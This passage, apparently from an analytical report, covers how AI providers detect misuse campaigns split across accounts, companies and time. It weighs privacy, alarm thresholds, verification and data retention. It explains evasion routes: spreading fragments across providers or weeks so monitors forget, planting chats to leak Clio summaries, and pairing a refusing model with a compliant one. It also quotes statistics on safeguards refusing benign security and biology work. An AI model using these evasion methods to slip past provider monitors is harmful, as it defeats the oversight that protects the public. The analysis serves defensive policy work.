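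Such records can also contain boasts. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned an undisclosed number of accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence operation. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the Russian operators used ChatGPT to write internal reports on their successes and to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved. OpenAI couldn't corroborate all their claims. Investigators therefore need outside evidence to establish what users did, even when stored conversations are good evidence of what they typed.

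Both operations had been active long enough to have effects. According to CNA, the Russian one had probably prompted public comments by politicians in several countries. The Iranian one had placed nearly 100 articles with real media outlets, the earliest in July 2025. OpenAI's findings may help those outlets correct the record, but they came too late to prevent the articles' publication.

### The privacy objection to reading across users

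To find a few campaigns, a provider has to process the conversations of millions of people who have done nothing wrong. Those conversations may concern illnesses, legal trouble or work secrets, and most users don't expect another person to read them. A search that exposes a censor's diary could also be used to expose a dissident's. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that systems like Clio could interfere with privacy and civil liberties if somebody misused them.

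The usual reply is that analysts see only summaries of large groups. Anthropic's privacy checker found no private information in the final summaries of 5,000 conversations, which supports this reply for ordinary runs. That test measured accidental leaks. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested what happens when an outsider tries to cause one.

Researchers ran a local copy of Clio on real public chats mixed with synthetic medical ones. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and planted fabricated chats designed to join the target's cluster and distort its summary. The attack revealed the target's disease in up to 65% of cases, and the answers it extracted were almost always right. The model that checks summaries for private details failed to detect major leaks. A minimum cluster size doesn't help much against this attack, because it counts accounts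 and conversations without checking that they belong to different people. It fails against someone who controls many accounts, and misuse monitors are looking for that kind of person too.

The attack succeeded less often as the number of chats grew, and nobody has shown it working on Anthropic's live system. Anthropic questioned how feasible it would be in practice but acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. In its August 2026 report on that spring's pilot, Anthropic said outside testers could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider outsiders who plant conversations, and argue that Clio needs a formal privacy guarantee.

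The best-known guarantee of this kind is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change a system's output. Applied to a misuse alert, it would mean that for a campaign with $g$ accounts,

$$P(\text{alert with the campaign}) \le e^{g\varepsilon}\, P(\text{alert without it})$$

where a smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stricter privacy. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the system raises a false alert 1% of the time. It could then detect a campaign of eight accounts at most 2.2% of the time, however clever its model. The limit disappears at about 46 accounts. A strict guarantee for each innocent user therefore also hides small campaigns, while still allowing the provider to notice large ones.

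Minimum cluster sizes have a similar effect. Tamkin and colleagues state that Anthropic's safety runs of Clio use neither these minimums nor the final privacy check, and that authorized staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Staff need to do this because bans apply to accounts. Anthropic promises users that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations and never analyzes a specific person's behavior, but that promise applies to research on aggregate patterns. For hierarchical summarization, Anthropic gives the summaries the same access controls as the originals, which implies that a summary can be just as private.

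So the reply works reasonably well for published statistics but fails for enforcement. In a misuse investigation, users are protected instead by rules about who may look and why. Anthropic limits the results of safety runs to a few staff, has people review suspicious clusters, and said in 2024 that it took no automatic action based on clusters alone. These rules are sensible, but users have to trust that the company follows them. The 2026 audit doesn't settle whether it does, because the audit covered the data that Anthropic shared with outside researchers.

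Even careful reviewers will read some innocent people's conversations. If a suspicious cluster holds 400 conversations and Clio makes errors at its average rate, about 12 of them don't belong there, and many of the other 388 may be harmless too. A provider could reduce the intrusion by having reviewers start with summaries, open a few conversations at a time and record a reason for opening each one. It could also delete its records sooner, but slow campaigns would then be harder to reconstruct. Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic retains none of their conversations. Clio excludes these customers' conversations, and investigators would have very little to review if a campaign ran through such an account.

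## Setting alarm thresholds when misuse is rare

Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 harmless conversations in a week, with 100 misuse campaigns hidden among them. It runs the clustering monitor at the setting where Brown and colleagues found that it caught 65.8% of campaigns and wrongly flagged 1.47% of harmless conversations. The monitor catches about 66 campaigns and refuses a request in 14,700 harmless conversations. If each detected campaign raises one alarm, about one alarm in 224 is correct.

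With $C$ campaigns, $B$ harmless conversations, recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the precision (the share of alarms that are correct) is

$$\frac{rC}{rC + fB}$$

Harmless conversations outnumber campaigns by 10,000 to one here, so $f$ matters far more than $r$. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.4% to 0.7%. For half the alarms to be correct, $f$ would have to fall to about 0.0066%, or 66 in a million harmless conversations.

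Even these figures are probably optimistic, because the monitor did worse as the share of harmless traffic grew. The test had a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, while this example has thousands.

### What a further review changes

The 1.47% already reflects some review. The monitor refuses a request outright if its individual score is very high. Before it refuses any other request, a language model reads that request together with related ones. A provider that wants fewer mistakes needs another stage, such as human investigators. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the investigators confirm 90% of the real campaigns they receive. The table shows how the outcome depends on the share of false alarms they clear.

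| Monitor setting | False alarms cleared by investigators | Harmless conversations still affected | Campaigns still caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No further review | 14,700 | 66 | 0.4% |
| Standard | 99% | 147 | 59 | 29% |
| Standard | 80% | 2,940 | 59 | 2% |
| More sensitive (85.0% recall, 4.30% false positives) | 99% | 430 | 77 | 15% |

A good review lets the provider use a more sensitive monitor and catch more campaigns, but investigators must then examine about 43,000 alarms instead of 14,800. At five minutes each, even 14,800 alarms would take 31 people a full working week.

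The table includes the 80% row because a reviewer's error rate on ordinary traffic can understate its error rate on flagged conversations. A second model might wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations but 20% of those the first model has already flagged, since both models react to the same things, such as exploit code. Investigators can make fewer of these errors by using evidence that neither model had, such as a contract showing that a company hired the user to test its systems.

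OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage automated check on the company's most capable public model. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a language model then decides whether the response falls into a prohibited category. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage, because each one adds only some computation and delay. OpenAI tested the system on borderline cases from real traffic, cases from its investigators and synthetic examples. Error rates from such a difficult selection can't be used in the formula above, which requires rates for ordinary traffic.

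### Errors per request and errors per conversation

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, reported a false positive rate below 0.2%, which looks about seven times better than 1.47%. But their rate is a share of requests, and the other is a share of conversations. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong refusal in a harmless conversation of 20 requests is

$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^{20} \approx 3.9\%$$

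That is more than twice the clustering monitor's rate. The comparison would be rough even in the same units, because the two tests used different traffic and attacks.

Independence matters because the same number of errors can fall on many people or on a few. At a wrong-refusal rate of 0.2%, a million conversations of 20 requests each would contain 40,000 wrong refusals. If the errors are independent, they affect about 39,200 conversations, nearly all of them once. If they are as concentrated as possible, they affect only 2,000 conversations, but the monitor refuses every request in them. Real errors lie between these extremes. Someone who asks one question about toxins will often ask several more, so one wrong refusal makes another more likely.

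A provider that assumes mistaken refusals are independent can badly misjudge its rules. Suppose it limits an account after three refusals in one conversation. It would expect to limit about nine innocent users per million conversations, but would limit 2,000 if the errors are fully concentrated in the same conversations.

### Waiting for more evidence

A provider can usually become more certain by waiting for more fragments. Suppose one in 10,000 linked groups of requests belongs to a campaign, and each suspicious fragment is ten times as likely to appear in a campaign as in an innocent group. Each fragment then multiplies the odds of a campaign by ten.

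| Suspicious fragments seen | Probability of a campaign |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 91% |
| 6 | 99% |

If the attacker needs only six fragments, a provider that waits for 99% certainty reaches it only as the attacker finishes. Suspending every group after three fragments would stop campaigns halfway, but ten out of eleven suspensions would be mistaken.

The right moment to act depends on what the response costs. Let $p$ be the probability of a campaign, $b$ the harm that the response prevents if there is one, and $c$ the harm it does to innocent users if there isn't. The response is worthwhile when

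$$p > \frac{c}{b + c}$$

If a short delay does 1 unit of harm to an innocent user and prevents 100 units in a real campaign, it is worthwhile when the probability of misuse is above about 1%. If a suspension does 400 units of harm to an innocent user and also prevents 100, it is worthwhile only above 80%. With these numbers, the provider could slow its replies from the third fragment and suspend the accounts after the fifth. The benefit $b$ also shrinks as the campaign advances, because stopping an attacker who already has what they need prevents very little harm.

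Waiting doesn't always make a provider more certain, though. A penetration tester working for the company under test might send all six fragments too. If there are 20 such testers for every attacker and their requests look the same, the probability of an attack can't rise above one in 21, or about 5%, however many requests the monitor reads. The provider needs a different kind of evidence, and asking the user may be the only way to get it.

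### Matching the response to the evidence

OpenAI describes its range of measures in the system card and in its developer guide to safety checks. The last column of the table is a judgment about when each measure makes sense, not OpenAI's policy.

| Response | OpenAI's version | Evidence it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Monitors read more context for accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk | Weak |
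| Slower service | OpenAI holds back a reply while it runs another check | Weak |
| Request for verification | OpenAI prompts the user to apply for trusted access | Weak to moderate |
| Human review | Staff examine some of the accounts that pass a risk threshold | Weak to moderate |
| Refusal | OpenAI blocks a reply, or refuses a broader range of requests from the account | Strong |
| Suspension | OpenAI limits access to a model or bans the account | Strong |

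The closer monitoring may start too late for a campaign spread over many accounts. OpenAI reserves the wider context for accounts it already considers higher-risk, and an account that has sent one innocuous fragment would give OpenAI little reason to see it that way.

OpenAI used another mild response earlier in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, it rerouted suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity. Innocent users whose requests were flagged still got an answer. Rerouting works less well against misuse split across many calls, because a fragment may be simple enough for the weaker model to handle.

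At that time, OpenAI also planned to replace most account-level checks with request-level ones. Refusing one request harms an innocent user less than restricting their account, but a monitor that examines only one request at a time will miss a campaign split across many. A provider can avoid this conflict by using the account's whole history to judge each request and, if the evidence is moderate, refusing only that request.

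Mistakes also matter more when the provider can't undo them, so a permanent block needs much stronger evidence than a temporary limit. An additional safety check delays a reply only a little, and OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that a notice of such a check doesn't mean the company has found a violation. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporary limits on API access that last seven days, unless support restores access sooner on request. But the developer guide also describes blocks on individual users after "high confidence" violations, currently for suspicious biological or chemical activity, and states that OpenAI cannot lift them.

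The damage also depends on how many people share the account. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can tag each request with a safety identifier, a code for the individual user. OpenAI can limit that user's access to its cyber models after human review and warnings. Without these codes, it may cut off the whole organization. The codes help honest companies protect their other customers, but OpenAI has to trust the company to assign them correctly, and an attacker who controls the company's account could assign them dishonestly.

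Warnings are fair to innocent users, but they also alert attackers. In a split campaign, the attacker could then move the remaining fragments to other accounts. A provider that suspects serious harm may therefore prefer to watch closely and then act against all the linked accounts at once.

The last measure on the list in OpenAI's system card is a ban. Reporting to the authorities normally requires stronger evidence than a ban does, because the provider can't call off an investigation once its report has started one. The report would have to explain why the provider believes the accounts belong together, since there may be nothing incriminating in any single account. An imminent threat to someone's life could justify reporting sooner.

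### People whose ordinary work looks like an attack

Safeguards most obviously hinder security testers. OpenAI measured how often Astra completed tasks that defenders might legitimately need. With standard safeguards, it completed 2.4% of the tasks that required a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that shows a weakness is real. When OpenAI relaxed the safeguards for approved defenders, the figure rose to 92%. For cyber red-teaming tasks, it rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Astra was therefore able to do most of this work, but the standard safeguards prevented it.

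As in the test of the clustering monitor, many of these refusals might not count as false positives if judged by the provider's policy, because OpenAI deliberately restricts some of this work for unverified users.

The system card includes a test relevant to biologists, run by SecureBio, an outside organization. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, and 4.7% of benign requests. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% and 1%, respectively. These figures count evasive answers as refusals.

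The new safeguards refuse a much larger share of harmful requests and only a slightly larger share of benign ones, but when misuse is rare, most of the added refusals are of benign requests. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, then among a million requests Astra would refuse about 17 more harmful ones than GPT-5.6 Sol and about 37,000 more benign ones. A biologist who sent 20 benign requests like those in the test would have a 62% chance of at least one refusal, up from 18%, if the errors were independent. OpenAI may still have made the right choice, since a single success with a biological weapon could do enormous harm, but the added refusals of benign requests mostly affect people who work in biology.

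Teams that run many similar agents get more false alarms simply because they send more requests. Suppose a company runs 200 agents that each send 50 harmless requests a day. If the detector wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless requests, the company would get about 20 false flags a day, while a person who sends 50 harmless requests a day would get one every ten days. A provider that counts flags would restrict the company first. The provider could use the share of requests flagged instead, but an attacker could lower that share by sending more harmless requests.

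The agents' work may also look suspicious. OpenAI may act against accounts for repeated attempts at "scaled vulnerability research" when it sees signs of malicious intent or escalation. A security firm that checks hundreds of clients for a newly discovered flaw is also doing vulnerability research at scale, and its agents would leave similar traces in hundreds of sessions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the company's safeguards might interrupt legitimate long-running agent tasks, including some with no direct connection to cybersecurity.

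### Verified access for security work

Providers often can't tell a tester from an attacker by their requests alone, so they have started to check who the testers are. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals have to pass government ID and know-your-customer checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid plan and a physical security key to sign in. Organizations apply through a separate process.

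The program now has two main tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red. The 92% and 76.9% completion rates come from tests of Astra with Blue, so they describe access that Blue members don't yet have. Neither tier removes every safeguard. In the tests, Astra with Blue fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests.

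OpenAI describes its program for biological research as open to eligible researchers at approved organizations, so an independent biologist seems to have no equivalent to the individual route for security testers.

Verification also creates errors. OpenAI acknowledges in its troubleshooting guide that a technical issue in verification led it to remove access from some individual Blue accounts. It apologized and asked the affected users to reapply, without guaranteeing that they would regain access. The guide doesn't give the number of accounts affected.

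OpenAI offers limited appeals. Its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, but they can look into repeated blocks on clearly legitimate requests. Thumbs-down feedback doesn't immediately remove account-level checks. OpenAI's help articles don't give the share of appeals that succeed, so outsiders can't tell how well the process corrects mistakes.

Two posts on OpenAI's community forum show how this can go wrong. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes passing the identity check but still being turned down. Support said it could not escalate the case. The researcher also reports that Anthropic's equivalent program approved them at once.

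The other post, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, is by someone who had been a member since April. Their work account wasn't eligible for the new security settings, and support suggested using a personal email address. The user then opened a new account, passed the identity check and got the same rejection. Nobody has independently confirmed either story, and two complaints can't establish an error rate. But the second fits OpenAI's rule that accounts managed by an employer can't use the required security settings.

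### What verification can't establish about later conduct

An identity check can establish who applied and, to some extent, where they work, but not what they will do with the access. A verified tester might later attack a former employer, or take on a client who doesn't own the systems to be tested. OpenAI states on the program's application form that it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

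The contract covers some of what the check can't. Organizations must tell OpenAI if the information in their application changes, keep their credentials from third parties and report suspected misuse. They are also responsible for everything done with their credentials, and the usual limits on their liability don't apply. These terms give an honest company reason to supervise its staff, but they are unlikely to deter an employee who expects to stay anonymous. OpenAI learns of a change only if somebody reports it or monitoring detects signs of it.

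Technical controls protect more against stolen access than against dishonest members. A physical key makes it harder for a thief to sign in as a verified user. For GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model, OpenAI also requires a list of approved network addresses, so a stolen API key shouldn't work from other addresses. Neither control helps if the thief is already inside the company's network, or if the verified user is the attacker.

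OpenAI also can't easily check whether a test has the owner's permission. It tells customers whose agents can take sensitive actions to compare each proposed tool call with the approved scope of the work, and to have a person approve ambiguous or high-risk changes. This is sensible because the customer knows which systems it has permission to test. If the customer is the attacker, however, the attacker would be approving their own agent's tool calls.

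Monitoring therefore has to continue after verification, but the base-rate problem gets worse. If verified users are ten times less likely to run a campaign, the precision of an alarm falls from about 0.4% to 0.04% at the same recall and false positive rate. The false positive rate would probably also rise, because verified testers routinely work with exploits. A provider might reasonably start to dismiss alarms from verified accounts, which would make those accounts especially valuable to an attacker. To avoid this, the provider could look for changes from the tester's declared work, such as a new target or network location, and ask for proof of permission before restricting the account.

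## Fragments spread across providers or over long periods

All the monitors described so far depend on one company's records. An attacker can leave each company with less evidence by splitting a campaign across companies, or by waiting to send later requests until the company has deleted the earlier ones.

A simple additive model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a monitor scores each request, adds up the scores of requests it has linked, and flags the group when the total exceeds 3.0. A campaign has twelve fragments that score 0.3 each. If $I_p$ is the set of fragments that provider $p$ receives, and each of three providers receives four, then

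$$\sum_{i=1}^{12} s_i = 3.6 > 3.0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad \sum_{i \in I_p} s_i = 1.2 < 3.0 \ \text{ for every } p$$

Even two providers would be enough to hide this campaign, since each would record only 1.8.

If the three providers pooled their totals, they would flag the campaign at its eleventh fragment, when the sum reaches 3.3. A single provider that saw every fragment would flag it at the same point. Pooling therefore recovers the evidence lost by splitting the campaign across providers, but it doesn't reduce the number of fragments that a single provider's monitor would need.

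Each provider could instead lower its own threshold to 1.0, which four fragments exceed. To estimate how often this would flag innocent people, suppose an innocent person sends each provider an average of one request scoring 0.3 over the same period, with the number of requests following a Poisson distribution.

| Arrangement | Campaign flagged? | Innocent people flagged, per million |
|---|---|---|
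| Separate totals, threshold 3.0 | No | Almost none |
| Separate totals, threshold 1.0 | Yes | About 56,000 |
| Pooled total, threshold 3.0 | Yes | About 290 |

Four mildly suspicious requests to one company are fairly common among innocent people in this example, while eleven across three companies are rare.

The pooled result depends on the providers knowing which requests belong together, which is hard to establish even between accounts at one company. A score of 0.3 would also have to mean the same thing at all three providers. Pooling scores would not catch the relief fund, because its sessions all score close to zero. To catch it, the providers would have to compare the text of the sessions.

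### Combining a strong model with an unrestricted one

Some fragments may never reach a monitor. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, asked whether a developer can rule out misuse by testing a model in isolation. Their attacker has a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that mostly complies. Many harmful tasks have a difficult but harmless part, which the attacker gives to the strong model, and an easy but harmful part, which goes to the weak one.

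In one experiment, the goal was a program that did a stated job but contained a deliberate security flaw. The strong model wrote the program without being told about the flaw, and the weak model then added it. The experiment used 100 programming questions with three possible flaws each. A second experiment used 130 hacking tasks, which were harder to divide by hand. The weak model made up three related but harmless problems, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples.

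The table gives success rates. For each model alone, the rate is from whichever method worked better, asking for everything at once or dividing the task among calls to that model.

| Task | Models (weak, strong) | Weak alone | Strong alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with a planted flaw | Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Program with a planted flaw | Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
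| Hacking script | Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |

Dividing the task among calls to one model achieved little, so the gain must come mainly from combining the models. The size of the gain depends heavily on the weak model. Mistral 7B could already do a quarter of the first set alone, so Claude's help roughly doubled its success rate, while Llama's rose thirteenfold.

The exact percentages are less certain because GPT-4 judged whether the programs worked and Claude 3 Opus wrote the questions. The models are also several generations old. The result still matters for monitoring because Claude's provider received only an ordinary programming question. The additive model would score that fragment close to zero, and no other provider would have the missing evidence.

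Jones and colleagues recommend that developers test their models in combination with others and repeat the tests after release, since any new model can create new combinations. These tests could show a developer which harmless capabilities are most useful to attackers, but they wouldn't let a monitor distinguish an attacker's programming question from a student's.

### Work that leaves no provider record

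The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. If an attacker runs the model on their own computer, no provider receives the calls and there is no log to examine later. If the attacker instead uses a company that hosts the model, that company receives the calls but may not have a misuse monitor.

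The further open-weight models lag behind, the more work must still pass through a monitored provider. The 2026 tests by Brown and colleagues suggest that some security work already doesn't need to. GLM-5, an open-weight model, solved most of the hard exercises and gained nothing from GPT-5.2's help.

Those exercises are short and self-contained, so they are weak evidence about an intrusion that lasts for weeks. The group that targeted roughly fifty organizations in 2026 used Claude, although it could have downloaded an open-weight model. Perhaps Claude was enough better to justify the risk of detection, or perhaps it was just more convenient. Anthropic's reports can't show how many other groups chose open-weight models, because a group that ran everything locally would never appear in them.

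As open-weight models improve, the share of any given task that needs a monitored model should shrink. The remaining requests are likely to cover the hardest part of the task, and there may be only a few of them. If the attacker in the additive model ran eight of the twelve fragments locally, the other four would total 1.2 even if every provider pooled its records.

### How monitors forget

An attacker can also divide the evidence by spreading fragments over time, for example by sending all twelve to the same provider, one a week.

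A fixed window counts only what falls inside a set period. A 30-day window contains at most five weekly fragments, so the total peaks at 1.5.

A decaying score fades gradually instead of disappearing on a particular day. If $\Delta$ days have passed since the last request and the score halves every $h$ days, the total after request $t$ is

$$A_t = 2^{-\Delta/h}\, A_{t-1} + s_t$$

With a half-life of 30 days, the total reaches 1.72 after twelve weekly fragments. It would never exceed 2.01, however many more arrived, because at that level it would lose as much each week as a new fragment adds. This method preserves some trace of old requests, but only as a number, so a reviewer can't use it to reread them.

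When its memory fills, TwinGate merges similar records into one. A merged record can show that somebody asked about charity registrations, but it may lose the registration number that would expose the relief fund.

Isak and Dressman's checklist is another kind of condensed record. An alert based on it can show an investigator that a user has, for example, four of an attack's six components. A list that short could be kept for years, but it omits anything the experts didn't think to include, and someone must be able to link the user's sessions over that time.

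If a provider kept every score forever, a security student who sends one request scoring 0.3 each month would exceed the 3.0 threshold in the eleventh month without ever having planned an attack. Forgetting old scores avoids this false alarm. A provider that keeps scores longer needs either a higher threshold or better evidence that the requests serve one goal.

### How long providers keep the text

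Providers' retention policies cause much of this loss of records. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes API customers' prompts and responses within 30 days by default. A November 2026 version of Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a shorter default, under which the company keeps no conversation text except for its most capable models. For those models, which include the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 families, 30-day retention is mandatory.

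OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. As of February 2025, the same limit applied to OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to an answer on Microsoft Q&A.

| Company | Ordinary API traffic | Longer retention | With a zero-retention agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At most 30 days; 30 days required for the most capable models | Flagged text for up to 2 years, its classifier scores for up to 7 | No stored text, unless the law requires it or a safety system flags it |
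| OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Where the law requires it, or to protect the service or others from harm | No customer text in the abuse logs, with limited exceptions |
| Microsoft (Azure) | Up to 30 days | Not stated in the answer | No stored text for subscriptions approved for modified monitoring |

Keeping data for thirty days is long enough to cover some of the campaigns that providers have described. Anthropic's alarm in the espionage case came within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, and the intruders who stole a customer's API key used it for about three weeks. But a provider reviewing the weekly campaign on the day of its last fragment would already have deleted the first seven fragments. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time"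 but did not claim that detection required 30 days.

The retention exceptions for flagged text do little to help detect decomposed misuse, because they preserve only requests that look harmful by themselves. Providers delete unflagged fragments on schedule, so investigators who later identify a campaign may find a careless request from last year but not the more careful requests that were part of it.

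### Zero-retention contracts

Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let an outside company store their data, so providers offer zero data retention, under which they keep no prompts or responses after answering. A classifier can still check each request as it comes in. Anthropic keeps its safety classifier's results even for these customers, so it could in principle add up twelve scores of 0.3 without storing any text. But without the text, it couldn't easily tell whether the total of 3.6 came from an attacker or a security student.

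Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that operations such as state-sponsored espionage can be detected only when classifiers examine many requests together, so the company made 30-day retention mandatory for its most capable models from June 9, 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which Anthropic called the rule essential but expected it to be unpopular and a risk to its business.

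In August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks for zero-retention customers judged each interaction separately. Under their replacement, Private Safety Processing, software reads related interactions together while the text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of somebody who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another.

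Anthropic followed in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explained that eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention until the system was ready. The public beta began in late November. Anthropic therefore appears to have exempted some customers for nearly three months from a measure it considered essential, presumably because many of them had refused to use the models otherwise.

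Under the new system, customers keep 30 days of text in their own cloud storage, where Anthropic's software scans it. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* describes occasional 15-minute scans, but it's unclear whether 15 minutes is how long a scan lasts or the period it covers. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much history the software considers at once, so storing 30 days of text doesn't guarantee that the software compares the first day with the last.

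The alerts go to the customer's security team. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes them as "Safety Cases" that contain no prompts or responses, which the team can investigate using its own records. This works well for a stolen API key or a dishonest employee, because the customer wants to stop the misuse and knows what its staff should be doing. It works much less well when the customer itself is dishonest. Metz reports that Anthropic also receives an alert but can't access the data behind it. Anthropic would have to decide whether to ban the customer without seeing any text, and the customer would be the only source of further evidence.

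OpenAI faces the same difficulty with its limited signals. Under an exception called Safety Retention, it can store and review flagged text from specific zero-retention customers when it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. But it must first notify the customer in writing, and a customer running a campaign would probably then stop using the account.

These systems can also fail to connect activity across customers. If the software reads only one customer's storage at a time, it records a campaign spread over three companies' accounts as three separate totals of 1.2, even though all the fragments went to the same model.

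*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a September 2026 review of the two schemes, objected that software must decrypt the text to scan it, so a promise that staff can't see the data doesn't cover the company's systems. It also noted that neither company had published an independent audit. OpenAI has since released a technical white paper. According to Metz, OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide prompts from the company even while its model processes them. Any monitoring would then have to run inside the same protected system.

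### Cloud companies and other intermediaries

Many customers reach a model through a company that didn't develop it. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud's service, the cloud company handles the data and keeps retained text in its own environment. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the cloud company also operates the safeguards. According to an answer on Microsoft's forum, prompts sent to OpenAI's models through Azure also stay with Microsoft.

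Records of one model's use can therefore be spread across several companies. An attacker who used Claude directly, through Amazon and through Google would split the campaign's records among the three. Even if all three used the same monitor, supplied by Anthropic, Anthropic might still have no total for the whole campaign.

A routing service forwards each request to whichever company's model the customer chooses. It could see that fragments sent to several providers came from one customer, whereas each provider may see only the routing service's account. The routing service may therefore be the best place to combine the fragments, but it has less reason than a model developer to build a misuse monitor, and it may have promised its customers not to keep their prompts.

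### What companies tell one another

The large American developers share information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they fund. Meserole (2026), its executive director, listed six member firms in testimony to Congress: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that lawyers and technical experts from the firms helped define what the firms could exchange. The firms signed the agreement in March 2025, and participation is voluntary.

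The Frontier Model Forum's information exchange covers vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats to the models, and dangerous capabilities, according to its *FMF Information Sharing*. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared information on all of these, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, but gives no figures for how much they shared or how many attacks this helped to stop.

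The threat category is the most relevant to split campaigns, since it can include information about suspected attackers and technical indicators such as network addresses. If one provider bans an account and shares its network address, another can search its own records for that address. However, the Forum defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or manipulate them. Someone who opens an ordinary account and asks four innocuous questions arguably does neither. The additive model requires members to exchange suspicion scores for accounts that none of them has identified as malicious, and nothing in the published description suggests that they do.

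Members may have gone further in cases of model copying. A blog post titled *Frontier Model Forum*, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing detection methods in April 2026 to counter Chinese companies that trained on their models' outputs. The post is a weak source, and a company can notice copying on its own more easily than split misuse.

Both legal and technical limits restrict what providers can share with each other. Sharing information about customers can breach privacy law or the provider's contracts, and exchanges between competitors can raise antitrust concerns. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage responsible sharing. Even with complete legal protection, a provider can't share text that it has deleted or never held, and an alert from a customer's private storage contains very little to pass on.

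Government could provide another channel. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that the US Department of Homeland Security set up a center where AI developers, data center operators and government agencies exchange warnings, including early signs of coordinated campaigns. It criticizes the version in the US government's AI Action Plan for covering critical industries that use AI but leaving out the companies that develop it. Compulsory incident reports would be a poor substitute. As the Frontier Model Forum describes them, they normally go only from industry to an authority, after an incident.

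### Matching requests without revealing them

Providers might be able to compare requests without showing each other the text. *BinaryShield* (2025) tested a way for services to warn each other about prompt injection. When one service suspects an attack, it converts the prompt into a fingerprint, a list of ones and zeros that resembles the lists for similar prompts. It then flips some of the digits at random before sharing the fingerprint. Another service counts the positions where this fingerprint differs from one of its own (the Hamming distance) and treats a small distance as a match. Because each service flips the digits itself, none has to trust a central organization with the original prompts.

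A setting $\alpha$ controls the balance between privacy and accuracy. Under the usual rule for this kind of noise, the software flips each digit with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\alpha}}$$

At $\alpha = 3$, the noise flips about 4.7% of the digits. Two noisy 1,000-digit fingerprints of the same prompt would then differ at about 90 positions, while those of unrelated prompts would differ at about 500, so a match is easy to recognize. At $\alpha = 0.5$, two fingerprints of the same prompt would differ at about 470 positions. Across millions of comparisons, fingerprints of unrelated prompts would often be that close by chance. At $\alpha = 0$, every digit is random and the fingerprint is useless.

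The method looks for the same attack at several services, which is a narrower problem than detecting misuse split into fragments. A service fingerprints a prompt only after flagging it, and it may never flag the fragments of a split campaign. The fragments also differ from one another, so even if every provider fingerprinted all its traffic, the lookup of a charity's number wouldn't match the request for a donation page.

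Providers could try to solve this by sharing fingerprints of each request's likely goal, made with an encoder trained like TwinGate's. Nobody appears to have tested this between companies. The providers would all need the same encoder, and they would have to share fingerprints of innocent people's requests, since they couldn't know in advance which requests were fragments. False matches, already a problem for TwinGate within one stream of traffic, would then also link strangers who use different companies' models.

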